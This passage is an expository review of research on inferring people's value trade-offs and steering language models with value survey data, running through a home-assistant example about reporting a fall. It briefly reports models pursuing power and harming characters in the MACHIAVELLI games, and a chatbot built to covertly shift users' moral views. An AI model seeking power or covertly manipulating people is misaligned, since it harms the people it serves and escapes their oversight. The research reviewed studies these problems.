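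These are good results in an easy setting. The simulated agents did follow a weighted sum, so the tests can't show whether people do. The comparisons came from the true scores and contained no human error. When learning the weights, the program had access to each agent's complete policy instead of a limited sample of its behaviour. The home assistant would see only a few of the woman's choices, some of them mistakes. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues have tested a related method on real data about single decisions, but not on sequences of decisions.

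### What value similarity could add

Similarity data might help in two ways, though both are only proposals. The first is to pull noisy weights towards a known structure. Suppose the woman's behaviour suggests a weight of 0.20 for security, with a standard error of 0.10, while her weights for related values, such as conformity, suggest 0.35. If the second estimate is equally uncertain and its error is independent, the best combined estimate is the average, 0.275, with a standard error of about 0.07. If its standard error is instead 0.30, it should make up only a tenth of the average, which gives a combined weight of 0.215.

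The second case is probably more realistic, since Pakizeh and colleagues' experiment found that the relatedness of two values barely predicted how far apart individuals rated them. Schwartz's structure also describes importance scores, whereas trade-off weights change with the ranges of outcomes. So an assistant would have to apply the structure to the woman's priorities first, then adjust for the ranges.

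The second use is to avoid counting the same thing twice. Suppose the survey lists "security" and "safety" separately, and the woman scores both at 4 and self-direction at 5. The duplicate lowers the softmax weight on self-direction from 0.731 to 0.576, and the assistant switches from keeping quiet to calling the daughter, even though only the list of values has changed. ACT Treasury, the finance department of the Australian Capital Territory, warns public officials about this kind of double counting.

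A simple correction would divide each value's weight by the sum of its similarities to every value on the list, including itself, and then rescale the weights to sum to 1. If security and safety have a similarity of 1 to each other and 0 to self-direction, each loses half its weight, and rescaling returns self-direction's weight to 0.731. If the similarity between security and safety is 0.8 instead, self-direction's weight is 0.71, and the assistant still keeps quiet.

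The correction is better based on judgements of how similar two values are in meaning than on correlations. Time and fuel are correlated on Shanghai's roads, but a driver who cares about both has two reasons to take the faster road, and both should count. This is why, under the British guidance, analysts should not drop a criterion just because its scores correlate with another's. Judgements of meaning are imperfect too, since people may judge two values to be alike and still care about each for its own sake.

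Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues describe two proposals for adding structure to a value system. Karanik and others combine a person's importance scores with a theory of how values interact, such as Schwartz's. Osman and D'Inverno arrange values in a hierarchy from general to specific. The method of Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues currently treats every value as separate, but they list the hierarchy as a possible extension.

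The assistant could also check for double counting by asking the woman about combined swings. If moving both security and safety from worst to best is worth no more to her than moving security alone, they are the same value to her, regardless of how similar other people find them.

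## What happens when language models are trained or steered with value survey data?

A language model has no list of trade-off weights that a programmer could fill in, so if the home assistant runs on one, it has to get its priorities from training or instructions. AI companies currently set these priorities in written documents. OpenAI calls its document the Model Spec, and reorganised it in October 2026 around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI explains in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (2026) that faithfulness is the foundation, and that models should serve what people value within firm boundaries that OpenAI sets. Instructions are ordinarily the clearest signal of what people value, but models need judgement in situations that instructions don't cover.

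The fall is such a case because the woman and her daughter have given opposite instructions. Human agency is a reason to keep quiet, harm minimisation is a reason to call, and neither value has a number attached. Several research teams have tested whether survey-style numbers can steer a model more precisely.

### Training on survey answers

In *Survey-to-Behavior* (later retitled *From Value Conditioning to Behavioral Shift*), Nie, Mai and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned three small open models (Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 8B and Falcon3 7B). The first version covered 20 values, Schwartz's 19 plus objectivity. The team wrote 594 sentences expressing these values and asked each model to rate, from 1 to 6, how much each sentence motivated its actions.

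The researchers first recorded the model's own ratings. Then they picked one value, replaced its ratings with a low number such as 1, kept the rest, and trained the model to give the altered answers. Using several wordings of the question produced 16,000 training examples, each with a single digit as the correct answer. They also trained a control model the same way on the unaltered ratings, so any difference between the models came from the changed digits.

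The training used no human survey answers, so the experiment tests whether a model can learn a numerical profile but doesn't show whether a real person's profile would be useful.

The models' learning extended to sentences they had not seen, where ratings for the chosen value fell by about two points on average (2.24 for Qwen3, 2.03 for Llama and 1.87 for Falcon3). Ratings for the other values changed by only 0.12 to 0.21.

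The next test used posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong. GPT-4o labelled each post with the main value at stake and the verdicts to expect from people who hold that value strongly and from people who hold it weakly. In one post, someone who has just got out of debt refuses to lend money to a friend. A person who cares a lot about personal security should side with the poster, so training the model to put less weight on that value should make it less likely to side with them.

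Nie and colleagues measured this with a "probability gain", which adds the fall in one verdict's probability to the rise in the other's. If "not in the wrong" drops from 60% to 50% and "in the wrong" rises from 30% to 40%, the gain is 20 points. This counts the same shift twice, so Qwen3's average gain of 11.4 points means roughly six points of probability moved from one verdict to the other. Llama and Falcon3 averaged gains of 2.9 and 0.9 points.

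The table compares the two tests for six of the values with about 500 posts each. The first number is the fall in the rating, and the second is the probability gain.

| Value | Qwen3 | Llama 3.1 | Falcon3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal security | 1.32, 34.4 | 1.80, 5.3 | 2.23, −6.4 |
| Concern for people in general | 1.24, 32.6 | 1.32, 5.2 | 1.23, 6.1 |
| Being dependable | 1.54, 16.4 | 2.12, 5.4 | 1.74, 1.3 |
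| Caring for people close to oneself | 3.20, 5.2 | 3.45, 4.1 | 1.05, 2.6 |
| Tolerance | 2.81, −4.7 | 1.42, −2.5 | 2.09, 3.3 |
| Interpersonal conformity | 1.25, −7.2 | 0.44, −1.5 | 0.02, 0.4 |

The size of the change in questionnaire ratings poorly predicted the change in verdicts. In Qwen3, the ratings for caring and tolerance fell most, but the verdicts moved most for personal security and concern for people in general. Falcon3 learned to rate personal security much lower, but its verdicts leaned slightly the other way.

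Nie and colleagues attributed the failure for interpersonal conformity to a mismatch between the training sentences, which were about saying please and smiling at strangers, and the posts, which were about boundaries and difficult relationships. This is a grounding problem, because the model learned a lower number for politeness but nothing in the training connected that number to family quarrels. An assistant trained on the woman's answer about "secure surroundings" might likewise learn nothing about phone calls to her daughter.

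### From verdicts to actions

Judging a stranger's behaviour is different from acting, so Nie and colleagues also had the models play MACHIAVELLI, a set of 134 text-based games in which players pursue goals and can lie, harm others or seize power. Scores are scaled so that a player choosing at random gets 100. This time the researchers trained each model on a whole value profile. The profile meant to reduce power-seeking set both power values to 1, achievement to 3, dependability to 4 and concern for people in general to 5, and kept the model's own ratings for all other values.

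With this profile, Qwen3's power-seeking fell from 128 to 102 and its harm to other characters fell from 194 to 102, but its moral violations stayed at 97. These changes were large, even though the training contained nothing about games. A different profile, designed specifically to reduce harm, lowered it only to 141 on average, and the result varied widely between runs.

Llama's moral violations rose from 88.5 to about 92 under all three profiles meant to improve its behaviour, including the one aimed at violations. Falcon3 hardly changed. Nie and colleagues point out that Qwen3 started out behaving much worse than the others, so it had more room to improve.

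I think this shows that training on value survey data can change how a model behaves, at least in one model. It doesn't show that a developer can predict how a model trained on a given value profile will behave, and the home assistant's maker would need to predict that before letting the assistant decide whom to call.

### Side effects on other values

Training a model towards one value may also change others. Chen and Shen (2026) proposed a way to measure this in *Value Alignment Tax*. They wrote scenes set in 12 countries, each with actions that support or violate particular values, and had models rate the actions before and after steering. The ratings give each of Schwartz's ten values a score in each scene, and a value's shift is the change in that score.

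The simplest measure of a side effect divides the average shift in another value by the gain in the target. If training raises security by 0.20 and self-direction falls by 0.05, the side effect is −0.25. The tax itself measures something else, which is whether two values' shifts rise and fall together from scene to scene. Chen and Shen calculate the rank correlation *r* between the shifts for every pair of values and combine them:

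tax = √(Σ*r*² / *n*)

where *n* is the number of values. A high tax means that the values move as a block, so a developer can't easily adjust one alone.

Squaring the correlations removes their sign, so helpful and harmful side effects both raise the tax. Some harmful side effects may also not register at all. If training towards security lowers self-direction by the same amount in every scene, that constant shift can't correlate with anything and adds nothing to the tax, even though the woman loses some independence each time.

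Chen and Shen used prompts with two to eight examples to try to raise security or lower power, hedonism or stimulation in DeepSeek-V3.2, GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Qwen3-4B. The gains ranged from 0.83 for lowering hedonism in Gemini to −0.18 for lowering stimulation in GPT-4o-mini, where the prompts backfired. The tax stayed between 0.09 and 0.15 throughout.

The printed formula can't produce numbers this low if it includes each value's correlation of 1 with itself, so the published figures must come from a slightly different calculation. Depending on that calculation, the typical correlation between two values' shifts is between 0.03 and 0.16. That is weak, though particular pairs may be much more strongly correlated.

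Chen and Shen argue that similar gains can come with quite different taxes. For instance, lowering power by about 0.11 in DeepSeek with four examples came with a tax of 0.09, while lowering it by 0.12 in GPT-4o-mini with two examples came with a tax of 0.14. But GPT-4o-mini's tax was at least 0.12 whatever the target, so its higher tax may come more from the model than from the gain.

They also trained Qwen in two ways to lower power. Supervised fine-tuning shows a model good answers to copy, while direct preference optimisation (DPO) shows it pairs of answers and which is better. Early in training, DPO had achieved no gain (−0.005), but the tax was already 0.122. Later the gain reached 0.120 and the tax was 0.126. The tax was almost as high before the target had moved, so most of it can't have come from moving the target. Chen and Shen write that supervised fine-tuning achieved higher gains,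 but in their table its best gain is 0.029, against 0.125 for DPO.

Chen and Shen say the side effects follow the value circle, because the values with the highest tax tend to be next to one another, often conformity, tradition and security. They also report that the strongest links often connect distant parts of the circle. Both findings could occur whether or not a model follows Schwartz's theory, since a value's total tax doesn't show which other values it moves with, or in which direction. A direct test would check whether the correlation between two values' shifts falls steadily with their distance on the circle. Kim and colleagues found that models told to express two opposed values favoured one of them, which is better evidence that the conflicts in the theory matter for steering.

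### When answers look human

*Do LLMs Have Consistent Values?* (Rozen, Bezalel and colleagues, 2025) tests whether language models have a coherent set of values, which is worth knowing before anyone steers those values. The researchers gave the 57-item portrait questionnaire to six models, including GPT-4, Gemini 1.0 Pro and Llama 3.1 70B. Each model answered it 300 times under each of five prompts and two randomness settings. The researchers treated the 300 sets of answers as a population, drew an MDS map of the correlations between values, and compared it with the human map from Schwartz and Cieciuch's 49 groups.

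Their measure of misfit, subtracted from 1, gives the share of variation that the two maps have in common:

| What the prompt added to the questionnaire | Variation shared with the human map |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 8–58% |
| A title and surname | 29–88% |
| Age, gender, occupation and hobby | 25–85% |
| A persona the model had written | 42–78% |
| One value that matters to the person | 77–90% |

With nothing added to the prompt, the models gave almost the same answers every time, but their answers to items about the same value conflicted. GPT-4 ranked obeying rules first and caring for close others eighteenth, while people ranked caring for close others first and obeying rules sixteenth.

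Naming one value in the prompt, as in "Answer as a person that is obeying all rules and laws", made every model's map of values resemble the human one. Rozen and colleagues found that this happened because the models gave the named value the highest score and, in all but one model, scored the other values lower the further they were from it on the circle.

That pattern is enough to produce a circle. Suppose four simulated people each put a different one of Schwartz's four higher-order groups first, scoring it 6, its neighbours 4 and its opposite 2. Across the four people, neighbouring groups have a correlation of 0 and opposites a correlation of −1, as in the idealised circle. So the result shows that models have learned which values go together, but not that a model has stable priorities of its own. The first row of the table suggests that these models didn't have stable priorities.

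*Teaching Values to Machines* (Yehudai, Rozen and Gera, 2026) extended the method to behaviour, using seven open models and more than five million questions. The study used prompts and did no training. The prompts asked the model to imagine being someone who greatly values power, for example, and described the value in a sentence. On a 40-item portrait questionnaire, the models' maps shared between 71% and 88% of their variation with the human map, in good agreement with the earlier study.

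The match improved when the simulated population had a realistic mix of people. Witte and colleagues had estimated that up to 53% of people have no single dominant value. When Yehudai and colleagues used an unprompted model to represent this group, the average match rose to 83%, from 79% when all ten values were equally common.

To assess behaviour, the researchers calculated how strongly each value correlated with each reported action in the simulated population, did the same for people, and correlated the two sets of numbers. This last correlation averaged 0.78 across models for a charity game, 0.73 for everyday behaviour, 0.64 for personality, 0.45 for the causes people donate to and 0.39 for helping others. Qwen3-235B had the highest overall average, at 0.68.

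These scores measure the pattern of the links but not their strength. If three values correlate with donating at 0.1, 0.2 and −0.1 in people and at 0.5, 0.9 and −0.3 in a model, the model gets a perfect 1. These links are mostly modest in people, so a model could exaggerate them into caricatures and still score well. If it were told that the woman values security, it might greatly overestimate her interest in alarms.

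### Profiles in numbers and in words

Yehudai and colleagues also compared a written description of a value with a filled-in questionnaire. The average behaviour score was 0.59 when the model was given only the sentence about the dominant value, 0.42 when it was given only 40 completed answers, and 0.56 when it was given both.

Most models did worse with the questionnaire answers than with the single sentence, even though the answers contained more detail. GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, did slightly better with the answers (0.68) than with the sentence (0.66), but Qwen3-235B fell from 0.56 with the sentence to 0.17 with the answers, so size alone doesn't explain the difference. The answers came from a model playing someone with one dominant value, which gives the sentence an advantage. Real people's profiles are more mixed, so a single sentence would leave out more.

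In *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation*, Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues (2025) had a language model summarise a person's past ratings as a short text about their values, then used the text to predict how that person would rate other items. The texts kept more than 70% of the useful information in the original ratings and predicted better than demographic facts did. The original ratings predicted best, but people could read and correct a text about themselves.

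Words can also express conditions. From "She decides who hears about her health, but call someone if she can't get up," the assistant can tell what to do both when she can get up after a fall and when she can't. It couldn't work that out from a 5 for self-direction and a 4 for security. But the model has to interpret how much weight to give "she likes her independence," and a new version may interpret it differently. A sensible assistant might base its decisions on the written profile and use the survey scores to check that the profile hasn't left out something she rated highly.

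### Turning a general survey into ten values

Large surveys such as the World Values Survey include far more people than any study of basic values, but most of their questions weren't written to measure Schwartz's ten basic values. *Do LLMs Have Values?* derives scores for these values from the survey answers. It uses a majority vote among five language models to decide which of the ten values each of 242 questions reflects, then converts each answer to a number from 0 to 1. A person's score for a value is the average of their answers to the questions matched to that value.

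In one example from the paper, all five models matched the question of how important friends are in your life to stimulation and conformity, though benevolence is the obvious answer. That match gives anyone who says friends are very important the top score on that question for both a love of novelty and a wish not to upset others, which are on opposing sides of the circle.

The five models learned from much the same text, so they can easily share a mistake. Their unanimous vote, which the paper treats as a sign of high confidence, is therefore evidence of reliability at most. To check validity, researchers would usually have psychologists assign the questions independently and test whether the resulting scores match portrait scores from the same people.

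The mapping affects the paper's main findings. The paper compares 106 models with about 95,000 people and reports that the leading closed models fall outside the range of human populations. On average, these models are 0.98 from the human mean, while the average person is 0.53 away. Stimulation was the top value for most of these models. If part of their stimulation score comes from answers that friends matter, the score partly reflects friendliness rather than a taste for excitement. The mapping probably has less effect on the finding that models' answers vary less than people's, because the same mapping applies to every model and person.

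The paper also predicts which of four methods can shift each value in two small models with the least effort: a prompt, step-by-step reasoning, fine-tuning or further pre-training. On a second dataset, its predictions were right in 14 of 20 cases. A prompt was enough in 17 of the 20, so a model's apparent values in survey answers are mostly easy to change, and always predicting a prompt would have been more accurate than the paper's predictions.

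### A value system made for models

In *Generative Psycho-Lexical Approach for Constructing Value Systems in Large Language Models*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2025) doubt that Schwartz's values are the right ones to measure in a model, since he developed and tested them on people. They started from text that models write. One language model picked out statements that express a value, another named the values, and a third scored how strongly each of 693 "subjects" (33 models, each under 21 prompts) held them. A statistical analysis then grouped the values that varied together into five factors: social responsibility, risk-taking, rule-following, self-competence and rationality.

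Ye and colleagues report that the five factors did better than the other system at fitting new measurements, predicting which of two models was safer, and serving as a target for training.

The new system has an advantage in the first task because it comes from the same kind of data. Most of the 693 subjects were created by prompts that each told a model to favour a particular value, following Rozen and colleagues, so the factors may partly describe how models act out instructions. Still, Rozen and colleagues' unprompted models contradicted themselves on Schwartz's items, which is a real reason to think his values describe models badly.

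The two systems serve different purposes for the home assistant. A developer who wants to know whether the assistant is reckless might well measure its risk-taking and rule-following. But the assistant needs values that describe people in order to represent what the woman wants.

### Questionnaire answers and conduct

Most of these results concern what models say when someone asks them about values:

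| Study | Models | What the researchers observed |
|---|---|---|
| Rozen and colleagues | Six, including GPT-4 and Gemini 1.0 Pro | Questionnaire answers |
| Yehudai and colleagues | Seven open models, up to Qwen3-235B | Questionnaire answers and a hypothetical charity game |
| *Do LLMs Have Values?* | 106, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.6 | Survey answers |
| Chen and Shen | Four, including DeepSeek-V3.2 | Ratings of actions in written scenes |
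| Ye and colleagues | 33 | Free-text answers and safety scores |
| Nie and colleagues | Three open models with 7–8 billion parameters | Ratings, verdicts on disputes, and choices in games |

Only the games required a model to take a series of actions with consequences, and the three models tested there, all very small by current standards, each responded differently. None of the studies included the strongest public models of late 2026, such as Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4, which can work as agents on long tasks. Those models probably follow a written profile more faithfully than Llama 3.1 8B would, but a survey can't establish that, because a model that answers a questionnaire according to a profile may still act differently when it can do things like make phone calls.

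None of the six studies trained a model on one real person's answers and then observed what it did on that person's behalf. Researchers could train one copy of an assistant on a volunteer's survey scores, give a second copy a written profile that the volunteer has approved, and give a third only the standard instructions. The volunteer would then judge how each copy handled the same simulated falls, missed tablets and worried relatives, without knowing which copy was which.

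## Whose priorities should a system use when people disagree?

An assistant that followed one volunteer's priorities perfectly would still need a rule for disagreements like the one between the woman and her daughter. Some decisions also affect many people at once. Suppose the woman's building has a sensor in the corridor, and the residents must decide whether it should alert the caretaker when somebody falls. The sensor can't identify who has fallen, so the same rule has to apply to every resident.

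A developer could combine everyone's trade-off weights into one set, or use a separate set for each group of similar people or for each person. With a single set, a minority can lose every time. In the earlier example, the assistant should keep quiet only if the weight on self-direction is above 0.65. If 70% of customers have a weight of 0.5 and 30% have a weight of 0.8, the average is 0.59, so the assistant calls a relative in every home.

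Giving each group its own set of priorities helps a minority only if the minority is large and distinct enough for the developer to find. Giving each person their own set suits unusual people best in their private affairs, but it can't settle what the corridor sensor should do, or whose set applies when one person's choice affects another, as the woman's silence affects her daughter.

### Combining everyone's weights

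Lera-Leri, Bistaffa and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Pluralistic Value Alignment*, developed a method for the first option. It looks for the weights closest to everyone's, and a parameter *p* determines how to measure closeness. For a single value, the combined weight is the number *s* that minimises

distance = (Σ *c*ᵢ × |*w*ᵢ − *s*|^*p*)^(1/*p*)

where *w*ᵢ is person *i*'s weight and *c*ᵢ is that person's influence. Suppose three residents have equal influence and give self-direction weights of 0.2, 0.2 and 0.8:

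| *p* | Combined weight | What the method minimises | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | The total of the gaps (0 + 0 + 0.6) | The median, which favours the majority |
| 2 | 0.4 | The total of the squared gaps (0.04 + 0.04 + 0.16) | The average |
| No upper limit | 0.5 | The largest gap (0.3) | The midpoint between the extremes |

At *p* = 1, the combined weight stays at 0.2, because raising it to 0.3 would bring it 0.1 closer to one resident but move it 0.1 further from each of the other two. As *p* grows, the largest gap matters more, and at *p* = 3 the combined weight is already about 0.45. Lera-Leri and colleagues call *p* = 1 utilitarian and the limit as *p* grows egalitarian, because the limit protects whoever is worst off.

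"Worst off" here means only that a person's weight is furthest from the combined one, so the third resident could be the richest person in the building. A smaller gap also doesn't guarantee a better outcome. If the sensor stays silent only when the weight on self-direction is above 0.65, it alerts the caretaker at 0.2, 0.4 and 0.5, and the third resident gains nothing from the egalitarian rule.

The rules also respond differently to how many people hold each view and to exaggeration. If a thousand residents had a weight of 0.2 and one had 0.8, the midpoint would still be 0.5. If the third resident claimed a weight of 1.0 instead of 0.8, the average would rise from 0.40 to 0.47 and the midpoint from 0.5 to 0.6, while the median would stay at 0.2.

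With three or more values, *p* = 1 can also produce a cycle. The method compares values in pairs, and three residents might rank them as follows:

- security, self-direction, conformity
- self-direction, conformity, security
- conformity, security, self-direction

Two of the three people put security above self-direction, two put self-direction above conformity, and two put conformity above security. These majority preferences form a cycle, so no set of weights fits them.

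Lera-Leri and colleagues illustrated the method with 34 European countries and two values, religiosity and permissiveness. A country's weight for religiosity was the share of its citizens who consider religion important in their lives. When all countries had equal influence, the combined weight was 0.504 at *p* = 1 and 0.580 at the limit. When influence depended on population, the combined weight at *p* = 1 fell to 0.444 because large countries such as Germany and France are less religious, but at the limit it was still 0.580. That is the midpoint between Czechia (0.22) and Georgia (0.94), so the other 32 countries have no effect on it.

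The data don't support even the barely noticeable preference for religiosity that Lera-Leri and colleagues see in the 0.504. Religiosity has the higher weight in exactly 17 of the 34 countries. The two middle countries are Lithuania at 0.48 and Russia at 0.51, and every number between them has the same total distance from the countries' weights. The weights are also shares of citizens, so they don't measure how strongly anyone holds the value. The researchers present the case only as a simplified illustration.

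For shared decisions, it may be better to score how well each option turns out for each person and combine the scores. *Intuitions of Compromise* (2024) compares adding the scores with multiplying them (the Nash product). Suppose keeping quiet about the fall is worth 9 to the woman and 1 to her daughter, while a monthly summary that mentions any falls is worth 4 to each. Adding favours keeping quiet by 10 to 8, but multiplying favours the summary by 16 to 9. In one of the paper's cases, a man wants to send flowers to his friend's girlfriend in the friend's name to patch up the couple's relationship. Sending the flowers is the worse option by the sum but the better one by the product.

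A practical advantage of multiplying is that if the daughter doubled all her scores, every product would double and the ranking would stay the same, whereas adding could produce a different ranking. But the product depends on where zero is set, and neither ratings nor comparisons of values establish that.

### A set of weights for each group

*Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* develops the second option. The program learns one grounding for the whole society and several sets of weights. It asks each person which of two courses of action serves a given value better, and which they prefer overall. It then repeats two steps:

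1. Assign each person to the set of weights that best predicts their overall preferences.
2. Adjust the grounding and the sets of weights to fit the answers better, giving priority to the grounding.

As it learns, the program also tries out courses of action in the simulation and asks people to compare them. This keeps it from learning scores that fit the original examples but are wrong in new situations.

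Two measures describe the result. Representativeness is the share of a person's comparisons that their group's weights get right, averaged over everyone. Conciseness is the share of comparisons on which the two most similar groups disagree. More groups usually raise representativeness, but there is little reason to separate two groups that rank nearly everything alike. The program looks for a low value of (1 − representativeness) / (1 + conciseness).

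Because representativeness is an average, it can be high even when a minority is badly served. If the weights get every comparison right for 19 people and every comparison wrong for a twentieth, representativeness is still 0.95. Anyone using the method to protect minorities should also report the lowest individual score.

The researchers tested the method on simulated people in two environments. The first was the burning high-rise described earlier, with 15 firefighters who had five different sets of weights. The second had 28 drivers with 14 sets of weights, who balanced reaching a destination, the safety of pedestrians and a comfortable ride. The table shows averages over ten runs, measured on comparisons that the programs had not trained on:

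| Environment | Method | Groups found | Representativeness | Conciseness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firefighters | Earlier version, without questions during learning | 2 | 0.915 | 0.163 |
| Firefighters | Existing method that doesn't learn groups | 2–4 | 0.922 | 0.067 |
| Firefighters | New method | 4–5 | 0.968 | 0.049 |
| Drivers | Earlier version, without questions during learning | 1–5 | 0.771 | 0.051 |
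| Drivers | Existing method that doesn't learn groups | 5–9 | 0.890 | 0.031 |
| Drivers | New method | 4–6 | 0.908 | 0.044 |

The new method represented people best in both environments. For the drivers, it reduced 14 sets of weights to about five and still got 91% of comparisons right. Sometimes two groups with different weights behaved identically. In the firefighter environment, only 47% of the groups' learned behaviours were among the best possible trade-offs, though the rest came close.

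An earlier study used real choices. Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2025), in *Learning the Value Systems of Societies from Preferences*, analysed 388 Swiss train travellers who each chose between two routes nine times. A single set of weights matched 80.7% of the choices and put almost all the weight on comfort. Three sets matched 84.5%:

| Group | Travellers (average over ten runs) | Main weight |
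|---|---|---|
| 1 | 262 | Comfort, 0.92 |
| 2 | 88 | Time, 0.70 |
| 3 | 38 | Cost, 0.89 |

The single set therefore did not represent the travellers who cared most about money. The groups also made sense in light of trip purpose, which the program never saw. About 23% of travellers in the time group were on business trips, compared with 9% of all travellers. But the overall gain was only about one extra correct choice for every three travellers, and part of it was automatic, because each traveller joined whichever set fitted their choices best.

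### When people mean different things by a value

Both studies assume a near-consensus on what each value means, and the 2026 paper gives medicine as an example of a field that has one. Neither study tests this assumption. All the simulated people had the same grounding, and in the Swiss study the researchers wrote the definitions of time, cost and comfort themselves. The learned grounding matched those definitions perfectly, but this shows only that the program had learned them.

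Even in the simulation, the learned grounding for comfort agreed with only 75% of the drivers' comparisons. If a program scored 75% with real people, researchers couldn't tell from the score alone whether the people disagreed about comfort or the program had learned it badly. They could find out by giving several people the same comparisons and measuring how often their answers match.

The European data suggest that meanings can differ a great deal. On a scale from −1 to 1, the average judgement of divorce was 0.56 among religious Swedes and −0.50 among religious Georgians. Lera-Leri and colleagues treat these figures as different interpretations of religiosity. They may partly reflect other values, because respondents judged whether divorce can be justified, not whether religion permits it. Still, they fit the earlier finding that students in different countries associate different actions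 with the same value.

If a system is built on the false assumption that people agree on what a value means, it would treat differences in meaning as differences in how much people care about that value. Suppose the shared grounding counts only a caretaker's visits as security, but the woman thinks of security as a locked door. When she refuses the visits, she will seem to care little about security, and the assistant might then stop reminding her to lock the door.

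In *Decentralized Value Systems Agreements*, Hernández-Sánchez, Criado and colleagues (2026) let people differ in both grounding and weights. Each person has a limit on how far they will move from their own position, and two people stay linked only while an agreement is within both their limits. They applied this method to 876 people in the Dutch municipality of Súdwest-Fryslân, who had evaluated six energy policies. The strictest limits produced 45 groups, many with a single member, and looser limits produced eight, three or one.

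With eight groups, one group's favourite policy was to become the sustainable energy provider for the whole country, which was another group's last choice. A single agreement would have hidden this conflict. But the municipality may still have to choose one policy, and dividing people into groups doesn't determine which. The participants also never said how far they would concede. The researchers set those limits based on how far apart people's positions were, so the number of groups depends on the researchers' choice.

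### From what people value to what should count

Better methods for combining weights can't show how much a value ought to count. Suppose 90% of the residents rate conformity above self-direction. Most of them want people to fit in, but it doesn't follow that the corridor sensor should report anyone who comes home late. Someone has to add a premise about why the residents' priorities should count, and different premises support different uses of the data.

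One possible premise is democratic legitimacy. The residents have to live with the sensor, so they should have a say in what it does, even if some of them are mistaken about ethics. Ordinary survey data don't meet this standard, because people who filled in a psychology questionnaire didn't know that their answers might set a machine's weights, and they can't reverse the result. *Democratic AI is Possible* (2024) proposes a "democratic system card", which would document how a decision process works so people can judge whether it is ready for more power. Even a fair vote needs limits, because a majority could vote to put cameras in bedrooms.

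Developers could instead treat survey data as evidence, but not proof, of what matters. If 101 people each have a 60% chance of judging a moral question correctly, and their errors are independent, the majority is right about 98% of the time, but this falls to about 2% if each person has a 40% chance. People who grew up with the same prejudice also don't make independent errors, so surveying more of them may add little. On this view, developers should give survey results less weight when they know of a shared source of error, such as an exaggerated fear of crime that inflates the importance people give to security.

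A third approach is to use the priorities people would hold after reflection. Its best-known form is Eliezer Yudkowsky's "coherent extrapolated volition", which is roughly what we would want "if we knew more, thought faster" and had grown up further together. In *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) object that nobody knows how an AI system would work out what we would want. They add that a system that infers our wishes by watching us would be hard to audit.

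People seem fairly willing, at least in theory, to accept conclusions reached through reflection even when they disagree with them. In an online survey, about 1,000 Americans considered seven ways for society to settle moral disputes, including democracy, expert debate and very long thought. They imagined a future where everyone was wise and well-meaning, but the process reached the opposite of their own view on abortion. On average, they still leaned towards accepting the result from six of the seven, and rejected only the judgement of their friends and family. However, the sample wasn't nationally representative, people tend to agree with survey statements, and participants gave up nothing by accepting an imaginary outcome.

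### Asking which value is wiser

Klingefjord and colleagues tried to put some of this reflection into practice with a method called Moral Graph Elicitation. They argue that averaging values discards information about which values suit which situations and about what people learn as their values change. So they ask participants which of two values is wiser in a given context. They count a value as wiser if a person who has learned to choose by it no longer needs the other value there, because the wiser one clarifies what was important about the other or balances it with other concerns.

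A chatbot based on GPT-4 interviews each participant about how an AI model should answer a difficult question. If someone begins with a slogan such as "pro-choice", the chatbot asks what they pay attention to when they make such choices themselves. The interview produces a short "values card", which might contain an instruction to look for ways to help a person decide without pushing an agenda. GPT-4 then writes stories about people who move from one value to another, and participants judge whether the person in each story became wiser. When a majority agrees, the program adds an arrow from the first value to the second. The values and arrows form the moral graph.

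The researchers find the best values with PageRank, Google's algorithm for ranking web pages. Here it passes support from each value to those judged wiser. Suppose residents judge that "respect her privacy" is wiser than "report every fall", and that "help her tell her daughter in her own way" is wiser than "respect her privacy". The third value then also gains support from the first comparison, though nobody compared it with "report every fall". This works only if such judgements carry over from one comparison to the next, which Klingefjord and colleagues say needs more research.

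The method was tested on 500 Americans, chosen to represent the country by age, sex and political affiliation. Participants picked one of three deliberately divisive prompts. In one, a Christian girl asks what to do about a possible abortion; in another, a parent asks how to make a 10-year-old do his homework; in the third, someone asks what weapons the rioters of 6 January 2021 used. Half the participants finished within 15 minutes. The graph had 85 values and 100 arrows, with only one small cycle.

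Of the participants, 89% felt well represented, and 89% judged the result fair. For the fairness question, the researchers showed participants their own value with two neighbouring ones, one that others had judged wiser and one they had judged less wise, and asked whether their own had ended up in a fair position. People could agree without an opinion on the other 82 values, but many of them were accepting that others had judged another value wiser than their own. Participants also rated the process higher than one in which people vote on short statements, the approach behind Anthropic's Collective Constitutional AI.

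Klingefjord and colleagues also report that the method brings out expertise without anyone choosing the experts. "Informed autonomy", the value most common among women who had considered an abortion, rose in the PageRank ranking as more people took part, while its rank by direct votes fell slightly. This is a single example, and only about 13 of the 60 relevant conversations produced that value.

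Participants chose values cards written for their own prompt almost exactly as often as cards written for the other prompts (38.2% and 38.3% of the time). The researchers take this as evidence that the values generalise to new situations. But it could also mean that the cards are too vague to distinguish advice about abortion from advice about homework, which would undermine the claim that the method captures context.

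A later paper, *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025), includes the method among "thick models of value", which are meant to keep values intact as they pass from individuals to AI systems and institutions. It repeats the argument that the interviews uncover more than slogans. Klingefjord and colleagues had not yet trained a model on a moral graph, and they acknowledge that results may differ outside the United States. Their method also doesn't resolve conflicts in which one side must lose, for which they suggest voting or separate models. The woman and her daughter may find a value that satisfies both, but if the residents can't agree about the corridor sensor, they will need a vote.

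The stories may be the weakest part of the method. GPT-4 writes each one to make the change look like a gain in wisdom, and the researchers admit that a convincing story could sway participants. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) gives a reason to take this risk seriously, but its chatbot had instructions to nudge people towards changing their moral ratings of events without openly telling them to. The chatbot in Moral Graph Elicitation was not built to persuade, so the size of the risk is unclear. Researchers could measure it by showing half the participants a story in which the change goes the other way. If many of them also thought that person had become wiser, the arrows would depend partly on how well GPT-4 writes the stories.
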